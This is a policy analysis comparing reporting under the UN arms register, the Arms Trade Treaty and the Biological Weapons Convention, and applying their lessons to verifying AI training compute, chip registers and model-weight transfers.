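The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) requires its parties to report nearly the same figures that states report voluntarily to the UN arms register, so comparing the two should show what a legal duty adds. The General Assembly "calls upon" states to report to the Register, according to UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026). Under Article 13 of the treaty, each party "shall" report its arms imports and exports by 31 May every year.

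The treaty came into force in December 2014, and its first reports covered 2015. Maletta and Héau, in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, describe it as the first legally binding agreement to set international standards for the trade in conventional arms. Unlike the Register's form, the treaty's reporting form requires parties to include small arms and light weapons, and allows them to report licences instead of deliveries and a transfer's value instead of the number of items.

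### The same states under two rules

Wezeman found that by March 2019, 54 of the 89 treaty parties due to report for 2017 (61 percent) had done so. Only 48 of the UN's 193 members (25 percent) had reported to the Register for the same year. At face value, a legal duty more than doubles the rate of reporting.

This comparison is flawed because governments chose whether to join the treaty, and those that joined were probably more willing to report in the first place. *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026) shows that Europe has 22 percent of the world's states but 34 percent of the treaty's parties, while Asia has 25 percent of the states and 9 percent of the parties. European governments already reported to the Register far more often than others did, so the treaty would have had the higher reporting rate even if its reporting article had changed no government's behaviour.

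Comparing the same 89 parties under both systems is fairer. Wezeman found that 36 of them, or 40 percent, reported to the Register for 2017, compared with the 61 percent that reported to the treaty. Only 12 of the roughly 104 other UN members reported to the Register. So about 16 of the original gap's 36 percentage points come from which states joined the treaty, and about 20 remain when the countries are the same.

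The table shows this comparison for 2017 and 2024. The 2024 counts come from *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett 2025), a Stimson Center study.

| Treaty parties due to report | For 2017, by March 2019 | For 2024, by October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported to both | 35 | 57 |
| Reported to the treaty only | 19 | 15 |
| Reported to the Register only | 1 | 5 |
| Reported to neither | 34 | 36 |
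| Total | 89 | 113 |
| Share reporting to the treaty | 61% | 64% |
| Share reporting to the Register | 40% | 55% |

Twenty parties reported to only one system for 2017, and 19 of them reported under the treaty. One of the 19 was presumably Palestine, which isn't a UN member and so has no Register return to file. If the other 19 states had each chosen a system by coin toss, the chance of a split of at least 18 to 1 in the treaty's favour would have been about 1 in 26,000.

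So neither chance nor the mix of countries explains the gap. The legal duty is the obvious explanation, but the treaty differs from the Register in other ways that could also contribute to it. The treaty has its own secretariat to chase late reports. It covers small arms, so more governments have something to declare. It lets a government keep its report from the public, which four of the 54 did for 2017.

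The treaty may also have reduced reporting to the Register. European returns to the Register fell from 41 for 2013 to 32 for 2015, the first year the treaty covered, and some governments may have felt that one report was enough. If so, the 20 points overstate the effect of the duty. But the treaty could also have increased reporting to the Register, because a ministry that has collected its figures for the treaty can easily send them to the UN as well. In that case, even the 40 percent would be partly due to the treaty. Twenty points is a reasonable rough estimate of the effect of the treaty's whole reporting system, but nobody can say how much of that effect comes from the legal duty itself.

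The gap was only nine points for 2024, but by then the UN was copying many treaty reports into the Register, so the small gap isn't evidence that voluntary reporting had nearly caught up.

A binding treaty also leaves out governments that don't want to be bound. Solmirano counts 118 parties, 25 states that have signed without joining, and 52 that have done neither. The United States, Russia, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia are not parties. According to a UN transcript, Russia's delegate said that Russian standards were higher than the treaty's. Yet the United States and Russia, the two largest exporters of 2013–17, both reported to the Register for 2017. If the largest exporters stay out, a duty that raises reporting among its parties by 20 points can still cover less of the trade than a request does.

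### The treaty's first decade

By 5 October 2025, governments had filed 87 percent of the treaty reports due for 2015 but only 64 percent of those due for 2024. Of the 113 parties, 50 (44 percent) had filed their 2024 reports on time, counting reports up to a week late. Twenty-three parties had never filed a required report. Twelve of them were in Africa and six in the Americas, and 17 were among the world's least developed countries, small island states or both. Guinea and four Caribbean states had missed all ten annual reports.

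The fall from 87 to 64 percent looks worse than it is, because governments had nine more years to send in their 2015 reports. Using figures from the treaty's secretariat, Nijs gives the rate for most years as of the next yearly conference and as of August 2026.

| Year of transfers | Reports due | Filed by the next conference | Filed by August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 61 | 72% | 87% |
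| 2016 | 75 | 63% | 79% |
| 2017 | 89 | 54% | 75% |
| 2020 | 105 | 54% | 75% |
| 2023 | 112 | 57% | 72% |
| 2024 | 113 | 64% | 69% |
| 2025 | 115 | 61% | 61% |

Measured at the same stage of each cycle, the share of parties that had reported fell sharply in the first two years and has since stayed between 54 and 64 percent. In the latest figures, from the August 2026 conference, 70 of 115 parties (61 percent) had reported for 2025, and 41 percent had done so on time. Control Arms (2026), a coalition that campaigns for the treaty, congratulated the Central African Republic and Togo on their first reports.

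Much of the early fall in the reporting rate came from new members. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) gives the secretariat's calculation that, as of March 2026, the rate for 2024 was 68 percent overall but 83 percent among the 61 states that were already due to report for 2015. This means that about 51 of those 61 states reported, compared with about 26 of the 52 that joined later.

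The secretariat's explanation is that many newer parties lack an established system for controlling arms transfers, so they have no ready source of figures. This is plausible, but the governments keenest on the treaty probably joined first, which may also help explain why newer parties report less. Either way, the founding group's record is encouraging for supporters of a legal duty, because its reporting rate for 2024 was only four points below the rate it eventually reached for 2015, and late reports were still arriving.

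Poverty and small size don't fully explain who reports. Nine of the 50 governments that filed on time for 2024 were least developed countries or small island states, including Sierra Leone and Palau. France had still not filed four months after the deadline, although it is one of the treaty's "regional champions", which are supposed to encourage their neighbours. Lebanon and San Marino had never filed a treaty report, but both sent the Register a voluntary return for 2024.

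### Private reports and missing numbers

The treaty requires the secretariat to give each report to the other parties but does not require it to publish the reports. A party may therefore file a private report, which only the secretariat and the other parties can read. According to Stohl and Bramlett, the private share of reports rose from 7 percent for 2015 to 34 percent for 2020, and was 31 percent (22 of 72) for 2024. Nijs puts the share at 30 percent for 2025.

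Ten of the 22 governments, including China, Brazil and Nigeria, had never reported publicly under the treaty, and they account for part of this rise. Eight others, including Latvia, Lithuania and Georgia, had published their reports and then stopped. A few governments have returned to public reporting, including Finland and Greece in 2025.

Public reports also have gaps. The treaty allows parties to leave out commercially sensitive or national security information, and 15 of the 50 that reported publicly for 2024 indicated they had done so. Sweden marked some numbers and trading partners as classified. The Netherlands did not declare how many F-16s it had sent to Ukraine. Poland left out its imports of major weapons, as it did in its Register return, citing the treaty's exemption.

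Some evidence suggests that governments needed these concessions because the duty was binding. Stohl and Bramlett quote the treaty's working group, which explained that the form lets parties report values instead of quantities "in light of the more binding nature" of the requirement. The group wanted parties to be able to protect sensitive information without withholding it altogether.

These exemptions change the comparison with the Register. Of the 113 parties due to report for 2024, 72 filed a treaty report, 50 did so publicly, and 35 did so without indicating that they had withheld anything. Sixty-two of the same 113 filed a public return with the Register. The voluntary system therefore had more public returns from these states than the compulsory one, although the UN had copied many of the Register's returns from treaty reports. Much of the difference comes from the ten governments,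 including China's, that kept only their treaty reports private.

The ATT Monitor, a project that reviews the reports each year, has a stricter test. To count as "meaningfully transparent", a report must:

- be public
- separate the figures by type of weapon
- name the trading partners
- say whether the figures are for licences or deliveries
- give numbers or values

At the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), the researcher Alexandra Marksteiner said that almost half of the reports for 2015 had passed this test. For 2024, reports from only 26 parties passed, or 23 percent of those due, the lowest level so far. Control Arms pointed out one improvement, which was that more parties than in the previous year broke their figures down by type of weapon and distinguished licences from deliveries.

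The test measures how much detail a report contains, but it can't detect everything a government has left out. Marksteiner named Poland among the most transparent reporters in Europe.

Private reports still have some value, because Brazil's neighbours in the treaty can read Brazil's report, and that may be enough if the aim is to build trust between governments. But they can't compare it with anything from countries outside the treaty, which include many of the largest importers. The ATT Monitor counted about 500,000 exported items of major weaponry in the public reports for 2024, but only about 30,000 imported items.

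### What happens to a party that doesn't report

A party that fails to report faces no penalty under the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT). At their annual meeting, the parties' powers are mainly to review how the treaty is working and adopt recommendations, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* on the 2025 meeting.

Governments that don't report get reminders and offers of help. For the August 2026 conference, the working group drafted a recommendation for the parties to reiterate their "expectation" that everyone will report promptly. For governments that have difficulty reporting, it also pointed to a trust fund and to a database that matches requests for help with donors. When the group's chair asked delegations in March 2026 for new ways to promote reporting, none proposed any.

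Some of the help is practical, such as a manual SIPRI worked on with Cameroon that explains how the country's ministries should gather the figures. Paraguay told the same meeting that it could use a digital system to trace weapons from import to final user, but still had trouble reconciling its customs data with its other records. A legal duty doesn't solve such problems, though it may give officials a reason to ask for the money and staff to solve them.

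A state that fails to report is almost certain to be caught, because the secretariat publishes a list of who has reported. But there is no fine, so in the simple model of a company's decision to report, the expected fine would be zero. If the legal duty does account for much of the 20-point gap, it must work through habit, reminders, embarrassment or officials' respect for the law.

This makes the treaty weak evidence about national laws that can fine a company, such as the EU's AI Act. Those laws might do much better. The treaty is a closer precedent for an agreement in which governments promise each other to report on AI but face no penalty if they don't. By inference from the treaty's record, 60 to 70 percent of such an agreement's members might report within a year or two, with many of the reports late and nearly a third of them private. Stohl and Bramlett recommend that governments pass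 domestic laws requiring treaty reports, which would at least give officials an instruction from their own parliament.

### Did the treaty revive the Register?

Since 2021, the treaty's standard form has included a box that a government can tick to let UNODA base its Register return on the report. Governments could first use the box for their 2021 transfers. By early 2023 the secretariat had passed on 25 of the 68 reports it had for 2021, according to Nijs, and the number has since grown.

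| Year of transfers | Treaty reports passed to UNODA | All Register returns | Returns left if none of these states had filed otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31 | 65 | 34 |
| 2022 | 35 | 79 | 44 |
| 2023 | 41 | 72 | 31 |
| 2024 | 41 | 76 | 35 |
| 2025 | 41 | 72 | 31 |

Without reuse, the Register might have received fewer returns than the 48 it had for 2017, as the last column shows. That column is a worst case, because some of the governments that allowed reuse would have reported anyway. Germany, Italy and Spain all let the UN reuse their reports for 2024, and they had also reported to the Register for 2017, before the box existed.

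The source of the Register's growth since 2017 is a better test, and all of that growth came from outside Europe. Twenty of the 34 non-European returns for 2024 came from governments that had authorised the UN to reuse their public treaty reports: 11 in the Americas, five in Africa, three in Oceania, and South Korea. Wezeman's account of who reported for 2017 implies that at most five of these 20 did so. At least 15 therefore did not, equal to about two-thirds of the net increase of 22 since that year.

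Reuse therefore probably explains most of the recovery, which fits the 2025 expert group's finding that treaty reports had raised participation in Africa and Latin America. But UNODA also began holding training workshops in 2023, and some of the 15 may have reported because of those. Reuse also doesn't explain changes from year to year, since between 2022 and 2025 the number of reports passed on rose by six while total returns to the Register fell by seven.

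Much of the Register's recovery seems to consist of reports that governments had already prepared under a legal duty, so it may be weaker evidence for voluntary reporting than it looks. Of the roughly 81 UN members with no treaty report due for 2024, only six had reported to the Register by October 2025: Belarus, Israel, Kuwait, Thailand, Türkiye and Ukraine.

Reuse also made reporting easier, since a government that had completed one form needed only to tick a box. That may have been enough to get some of the 18 UN members that had reported only to the treaty for 2017 to report to the Register too.

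### Reports on biology

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention also exchange yearly reports, on matters such as high-security laboratories, vaccine production and unusual outbreaks of disease. Their commitment to report is stronger than the Register's request but weaker than the ATT's duty. The parties agreed on the reports at a review conference in 1986, and governments generally describe them as politically binding, which means that states have promised to file them but the convention doesn't require it.

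Parties filed a record 113 of these reports in 2024, up from 105 in 2023, according to the United Nations' *Championing disarmament*. The convention has nearly 190 parties, so about 60 percent of them reported. That is close to the ATT's rate and well above the Register's 39 percent for 2024.

Selection is a much smaller problem here, because almost every country belongs to the convention. The comparison is therefore evidence that most governments can be brought to report without a legal duty. But the subject matter is very different, and a government may find it easier to describe its laboratories than to list the weapons it has just bought. Participation also grew slowly, from only 17 parties in 1987, the first year of the exchange.

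## Whether self-reports can be checked

Laurance and colleagues pointed out in 1993 that the word "verification" appears nowhere in the UN Register's founding resolution or the documents that put it into effect. The Register's only internal check is that the exporter and the importer are both meant to report a transfer, which lets outsiders compare the two entries.

Customs officials use the same method on ordinary goods. They compare the flows that the exporting and receiving countries recorded for the same product and period, which the IMF's *The Use of Mirror Data by Customs Administrations* calls mirror data analysis.

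### Three attempts to match the returns

Wezeman compared the 2017 returns entry by entry. Exporters filed 306 entries, of which 81 recorded weapons in the seven categories going to states that had also filed returns. Each of the 81 should have had a matching import entry, but only 20 (25 percent) did. Similarly, 53 import entries recorded weapons from states that had also filed returns, and 20 of these (38 percent) had a matching export entry.

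The test was lenient. Wezeman accepted two numbers as a match if they were within 25 percent of each other, and accepted totals without a description. Even so, none of the 154 attack helicopters and 19 warships that exporters listed that year had a match in an importer's return.

SIPRI researchers had run similar tests on the returns for 1992 and 2014. The table leaves out transfers in which one of the two states filed nothing.

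| Year of transfers | Transfers between states that both filed | Both listed it and the numbers agreed | Both listed it but the numbers differed | Only one listed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 141 | 51 (36%) | 17 (12%) | 73 (52%) |
| 2014 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 6 (12%) | 39 (78%) |
| 2017 | 81 to 114 | 20 (18–25%) | Not counted separately | Not counted separately |

The total for 2017 is a range because some unmatched export and import lines may describe the same transfer with different numbers. The tests also used different standards. Laurance and colleagues allowed a difference of 15 percent for 1992, while SIPRI (2015) counted only exact matches for 2014. But the share of transfers that both sides listed at all doesn't depend on the standard, and it fell from 48 percent for 1992 to 22 percent for 2014. The returns don't seem to agree any better after more than two decades of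 practice.

### How much of the trade has two reports

These tests cover only transfers between states that both filed. A simple calculation shows how much of the whole trade that might be. Suppose exporters report a share *e* of all transfers and importers a share *i*, and that whether one side reports has no bearing on whether the other does. Then:

share that somebody reports = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − i)

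share that both sides report = e × i

A transfer goes unseen only if both the exporter and the importer fail to report it, so the first formula multiplies their failure rates.

In Wezeman's figures for 2017, the reporting states among the ten largest exporters accounted for 86 percent of world exports in 2013–17 (*e* = 0.86), and those among the ten largest importers accounted for 20 percent of imports (*i* = 0.20). The first formula gives 1 − (0.14 × 0.80), or about 0.89, and the second gives about 0.17. UNODA's estimate that the Register captures around 90 percent of the trade could therefore be right, even if outsiders can compare two reports for only about a sixth of the trade. If only a quarter of those pairs agree, as with the export lines for 2017, matching reports confirm about 4 percent of the trade.

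The inputs are rough because they cover five years of trade rather than 2017 alone, leave out every state below the top ten, and rest on the assumption that a state which files a return reports everything. Counting lines instead of volume gives somewhat better results. Excluding entries for equipment outside the seven categories, 36 percent of export lines went to states that had filed, and 88 percent of import lines came from states that had filed. With *i* = 0.36 and *e* = 0.88, at least one side reports 92 percent of transfers and both sides report 32 percent.

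The two sides probably don't decide independently whether to report either, since European states report often and trade a lot with each other. But this can't change the volume estimate much. Even if exporters had also reported every transfer that importers reported, the share with two reports would be only 0.20.

Importers' reports matter much more for checking the data than for collecting it. If the share of trade they report tripled to 0.60, the share reported by at least one side would rise only from 0.89 to 0.94, but the share reported by both would rise from 0.17 to 0.52. The American withdrawal would take 42 points off *e* and cut the share reported by both to about 0.09.

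### Honest reports that disagree

Most mismatches probably have innocent causes. Governments interpret the categories differently, or count a delivery in different years. Germany reported exporting a submarine to South Korea in 1992 because the two sides had signed the papers, but the boat was still on sea trials under a German flag and joined the South Korean navy only in January 1993. The United States doesn't report weapons it leases or lends, because it keeps legal ownership, but the recipients often report them. For 2014 Britain reported 8 Typhoon fighters for Saudi Arabia when the manufacturer said it had delivered 11. The British government explained that it reports a yearly average from licences that last several years.

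Laurance and colleagues found no evidence of cheating in the first year's returns, since they could explain every discrepancy between the returns and SIPRI's data in some other way. They also noticed that exporters' and importers' numbers agreed when a transfer came under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had its own inspections and exchanges of data. The United States and Greece both reported 72 howitzers that moved under the treaty. But the United States reported sending Greece 492 tanks, while Greece reported receiving 347.

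The check is much less useful when honest reports often produce mismatches. Suppose that governments conceal 5 percent of transfers (an invented figure), that every concealed transfer produces a mismatch, and that 75 percent of honestly reported transfers do too. A mismatch then raises the probability of concealment only from 5 percent to just under 7. If 10 percent of honestly reported transfers produced mismatches, a mismatch would raise it to 34 percent.

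Ordinary trade records suggest that much closer agreement is possible. The National Academies' *Innovation, Global Value Chains, and Globalization Measurement* (2022) describes a comparison of American and Colombian records in which the American data showed about 8 percent more transactions and 12 percent higher value. Totals can agree even when individual entries don't, so these figures somewhat overstate how closely the records match. Customs offices also have a form for each shipment, usually supported by an invoice, whereas a ministry compiles its Register return months later from whatever records it has.

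### Transfers that neither side reports

Two-ended reporting fails when both sides leave out the same transfer. Russia announced in 2017 that it had delivered at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus, and they took part in an exercise a few months later. Both countries filed returns for that year, but neither listed the tanks. The United States and India also both left out the new P-8I patrol aircraft that India received in 2014, although the American return listed the anti-ship missiles for them.

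In other cases only one side filed a return, and it left the transfer out. Russia, for example, did not report its aircraft for Egypt. The United States reported the first 18 of 36 Apache attack helicopters for South Korea in its return for 2016, but left the other 18 out of its return for 2017, along with three for Indonesia. Egypt, South Korea and Indonesia did not file returns for 2017.

Wezeman could find these omissions only by using outside data. SIPRI has published a list of arms deals since 1969, and its database covers major weapons transferred since 1950. According to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, the researchers use only open sources, such as newspapers, company reports, defence budgets and parliamentary records. They put uncertain dates and numbers in brackets, and may record the supplier or recipient as "unknown". SIPRI gives each type of weapon a value that reflects its production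 cost, so that it can total different weapons, such as fighters and frigates. A new Rafale fighter counts as 55 million units and a second-hand one as 22 million. The volume shares in the calculation above are based on these values.

SIPRI's data isn't fully independent of the Register, which is one of its most frequently used sources. When the two agree, SIPRI may have copied the figure, so disagreements are more informative. *Transparency in Arms Procurement* (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman, 2020) found that returns often conflict with what the same governments have published elsewhere. Everything that SIPRI found missing from the American returns for 2013 and 2014 had appeared in other sources, including Pentagon and State Department publications. This looks more like careless compilation than secrecy, since a government trying to hide a sale would be unlikely to publish it.

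An outside observer can catch errors that the Register's own method misses, as long as the weapons are visible enough for somebody to write about them. SIPRI's database deliberately excludes illegal deliveries, so a country whose report matches it perfectly could still have received other weapons.

### Who could confirm a training run?

A training run has no importer, so *i* is zero in the formula. The developer's suppliers could report in the importer's place, though applying the Register's formula to them is an inference. If developers reported 90 percent of frontier training compute and suppliers' records covered 80 percent of it, at least one of the two groups would report 98 percent, and outsiders could compare two records for 72 percent.

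The two records would describe different things, however. A supplier knows how many chips it sold or how many hours it rented out, and somebody has to convert this into training compute. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1 405B shows how closely the figures can agree. Meta says the model took 30.84 million hours of H100 time. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, the total is:

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

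The estimate from parameters and training tokens was 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the two estimates differ by about 17 percent. Restarts, or chips that ran a little slower than assumed, could explain the difference. The estimates agree more closely than most pairs of tank reports, but Meta supplied the figures for both, so the agreement shows only that Meta's figures are consistent with each other. The check would be independent if the chip-hours came from a cloud provider's invoice.

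Cloud providers already keep the necessary records, because they charge customers by the chip and the hour. An invoice can show who rented the chips, how many, and when, but not whether the customer used them to train one large model or ten small ones. Some developers, including Google, Meta and xAI, train models in their own data centres, so there may be no invoice to compare with their reports. Where the cloud provider is also a major investor in the developer, the provider's report isn't fully independent.

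### A register of chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a register of chips. According to a University of Cambridge summary, chip producers, sellers and resellers would have to report every transfer to an international registry, which auditors would check regularly. This is much closer to the arms register than a list of training runs would be, because chips are physical goods that have a seller and a buyer and cross borders through customs.

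*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains how inspectors might check the entries against factories' production logs, customs and shipping documents, and large cloud companies' purchase records. A batch of chips missing from the entries could therefore show up in several other records, most of which exist for commercial reasons. The proposal would also include surprise audits, which the UN Register has never had.

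A chip register would make it possible to estimate the largest training run an owner could carry out. If a company that registered 29,000 H100s claims a run of much more than 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, it probably has more chips than it registered. This limit is approximate because it assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed, and at full speed they could do two and a half times as much. The register would also need to track resales and broken chips, or its totals would become inaccurate.

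*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's objection that nuclear weapons are physical and countable, whereas AI's major advances take place in people's minds. This is a good objection to registering algorithms, but it is less persuasive against registering tens of thousands of expensive chips.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure they stay there, if countries let the inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because only a few companies make the chips and hidden sites may be hard to find.

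Future chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. That is often enough to identify a region but not a building. The method needs better protection for the secret key that identifies each chip.

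### Electricity, satellites and public estimates

Electricity meter readings also put an upper limit on how much computation a site could have done. An H100 with its share of the server, networking and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 29,000 of them need about 40 megawatts, or nearly 100 gigawatt-hours over 100 days. A site that used a tenth as much electricity couldn't have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations on those chips. The meter is accurate, but converting electricity use into operations depends on the type of chip and how efficiently the developer used it.

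High electricity use doesn't prove that a large training run took place, since the site may be serving customers instead. Internet traffic may help to tell the two apart. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that serving customers requires constant traffic, whereas training typically draws on data stored at the site. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell what a site is doing from power use alone if a government were trying to disguise the work, though temporary access to the code could make it feasible.

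Satellite images can show when a large data centre was built and how much cooling equipment it has, which analysts can use to estimate its power. The images can't show what the chips are computing, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite imagery only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public database of AI models, is the closest equivalent to SIPRI. It estimates training compute from the published number of parameters and amount of training data, from the hardware and time used, or, when a developer reveals little, from rougher evidence such as test scores. Epoch grades its estimates by confidence. High-confidence estimates should usually be within a factor of about 3 of the true value, the middle group within a factor of 10, and the least certain within a factor of about 30.

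Errors of this size are acceptable for following trends but not for enforcing a threshold. If Epoch put a model at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with its highest confidence, the true figure could be from about 0.7 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch also depends on what developers disclose, much as SIPRI depends partly on the Register, and it can't estimate the compute of a model unknown outside the company that built it.

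### Accounting for every chip-hour

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, separate two problems that the designers of a register might easily confuse. The first is confirming that the declared uses of AI chips were as described. The second is showing that there were no large undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. A developer could report one training run accurately and omit another.

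Researchers have proposed "compute accounting" for known data centres. The operator lists everything its chips did, a verifier confirms the entries, and the two sides check that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to fit an undeclared run. The 29,000 H100s above provide about 70 million chip-hours in 100 days, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 7 million of them. To rule out an undeclared run of that size, the operator would have to account for more than 90 percent of the hours.

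This gets harder as data centres grow. A site with 200,000 H100s would have to account for more than 98 percent of its chip-hours over the same period, or about 86 percent if the threshold were 10²⁶. A low reporting threshold therefore requires very accurate records. If several sites can share one training run, the records have to cover all of them together.

To confirm the declared entries, a verifier could re-run parts of the training. The developer would save the model's weights at many points, together with the data used between them. The verifier would then choose some of these segments at random, repeat the computation in a data centre that both sides trust, and see whether the result closely matched the next saved version. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *k* of them:

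chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5 percent of a training run's segments are falsely reported, checking 60 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, however long the run was. For Llama 3.1 405B divided into 10,000 segments, 60 checks would take 0.6 percent of the original compute, or about a week on 1,000 H100s. But Meta would have had to keep a copy of the weights for each segment, about 8 petabytes in total, even without the extra data needed to resume training. Using fewer, longer segments would reduce the storage but increase the computing needed for the checks.

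The calculation assumes that the verifier can always recognise a false segment, which verifiers cannot yet do. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run as an open problem. Even repeated successful checks on a declared run would not reveal a run that the developer hadn't declared.

### What is ready now

Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of verification that could each provide separate evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The six cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so they would miss smaller runs.

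The technical methods could eventually provide the strongest evidence, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them, so the error column below mostly gives sources of error rather than rates. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but they say most of the approaches they review need years of research. Methods that depend on people are available sooner, but nobody knows how often an employee would speak up.

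| Method | What it can establish about a training run | What it can establish about a transfer of weights | Main source of error | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip register | The most an owner could train | Whether the recipient has hardware to run the model | Unrecorded resales; no record of use | Proposed; many underlying records exist |
| Cloud invoices | Chip-hours, dates and customer | Very little | They don't identify the computation | Records exist |
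| Electricity meters | The most a site could compute | Nothing | Converting energy into operations | Meters exist; identifying the work is difficult |
| Satellite images | Size and age of a site | Nothing | They can't show activity inside | Available as a supplement |
| Epoch's estimates | Approximate training compute of known models | Nothing | A factor of about 3 to 30 | In use |
| Partial re-runs | Whether a declared run produced the declared model | Nothing | Faked segments; small differences in rounding | Needs research and a trusted data centre |
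| Devices between chips | Whether a cluster did only its declared work | Very little | Tampering; gaps in the analysis | Needs development |
| Features inside chips | Detailed logs of what the chips did | Possibly where a model ran | Insecure chips | Needs development; some features exist |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any false or missing report | An unreported sale or handover | Loyalty, fear or ignorance | Available now |

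Detailed logs could also expose a company's models and methods to a rival government, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem and have worked on "information barriers" to confirm that a warhead has the declared properties without revealing anything else about it. A device that reported only whether a training run stayed below a threshold would do much the same for AI.

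### Records of a weight transfer

As the third column suggests, most of these methods reveal little about transfers, because copying a model's weights leaves so little trace. For openly licensed weights, though, two-ended reporting could work better than it does for arms. The developer and the customer can each compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. If both reported the same fingerprint, they would almost certainly have the same model, without the disagreements over dates and definitions that arise with submarines. The fingerprints would stop matching once the recipient trained the model further.

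For transfers that neither side reports, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a closely monitored data centre. They also propose limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that the group can answer users' questions but can't take part efficiently in a larger training run. By inference, the same limit would slow the removal of weights. Because text takes up little space, a site that sends out 100,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, needs only 400 kilobytes per second. At that rate, the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 23 days to leave, compared with 11 minutes over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection.

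## What the gaps imply for the design of AI reporting

Governments settled most of the UN Register's rules in 1991 and 1992 and have changed few of them since. The designers of an AI register should therefore expect their first rules to last a long time. No published author appears to have drawn rules for AI reporting from the UN Register's record, so most of the lessons here are inferences.

### Who files

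States can report arms exports because they license them. For AI, the developer and the owner of the computers have the figures, so it makes sense to require those companies to report.

An AI reporting system would cover few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) argues that rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

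The main drawback is that a duty on companies works only in countries that have passed a law imposing it. Developers would object to the fines, and cloud companies would object to informing on their customers. But companies' promises are a poor substitute for a legal duty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for its plans to share information with governments, because its framework said only that it "may" or would "aim to" do so.

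Computer owners would need a lower reporting threshold than developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions early experiments with distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites. If four data centres each supplied 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, although the whole run used 3 × 10²⁶.

### Training at home, and the receiver's report

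An AI register should request reports of training runs and exports on equal terms from the first year. In 1991, governments put off deciding whether to treat arms production and arms transfers equally, and they still haven't decided. Equal treatment in an AI register would cover the leading closed models, most of which never leave their developers' servers. It would also address the Arab states' complaint that a register exposes buyers more than makers.

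The United States and China would probably object, as they would have the most to declare, and they could refuse to join. Asking governments to report only completed runs, some months after they finish, would make the request easier to accept but give other governments less warning.

Receivers' reports add little to coverage but are essential for checking exporters' reports, and too few arms importers file them. An AI exporter could make the receiver's report a condition of the sale. Germany does something similar with small arms. The German government's *Rüstungsexportbericht 2024* (2025) explains that buyers outside the EU, NATO and a few close partners must agree in advance to inspections after delivery. Officials checked weapons in seven countries in 2024, including Tunisia, Qatar and South Korea. If a country refuses an inspection it has agreed to, Germany generally stops supplying it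 with weapons of war until it allows the inspection.

A company that licenses a model could likewise be required to confirm receipt to its own government and give the file's cryptographic fingerprint. Inspections would prove less than they do for rifles, because an inspector who finds the weights on a server can't tell whether there is another copy elsewhere. Receiving governments might also object to a condition that exporters don't accept for themselves.

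### Nil returns

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites International Telecommunication Union figures showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. If every state with no training runs to report had to file a nil return, most of the returns would come from countries that could not have hosted a run. Small governments would object to the paperwork, and the arms register's record suggests that many would soon stop filing.

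Nil returns would be more useful from companies than from governments. If twelve data-centre owners have enough chips for a frontier training run and eleven of them file, the twelfth stands out, whereas a government that skips its arms return is one of more than a hundred. Requiring nil returns also means that a company hiding a run has to make a false statement, which is easier to punish than an omission. Companies would probably object for that reason, since an honest firm could miscount and file a false return by mistake.

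States could still file a rolling nil return, which covers several years, as they can for arms, as long as the register publishes their names. *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Controls* (Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar, 2020) found that the UN had given the number of rolling nil returns for 2016 and 2017 but not the names of the states that filed them, so outsiders couldn't tell those states from the ones that hadn't reported.

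### A public entry and a confidential annex

Twelve states filed private reports under the Arms Trade Treaty for 2016–18. Six of them also published a report for the same year through the Register or the OSCE, according to Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar. At least some governments that report privately evidently don't consider their figures very sensitive, so an AI form shouldn't have a single box that makes the whole report private.

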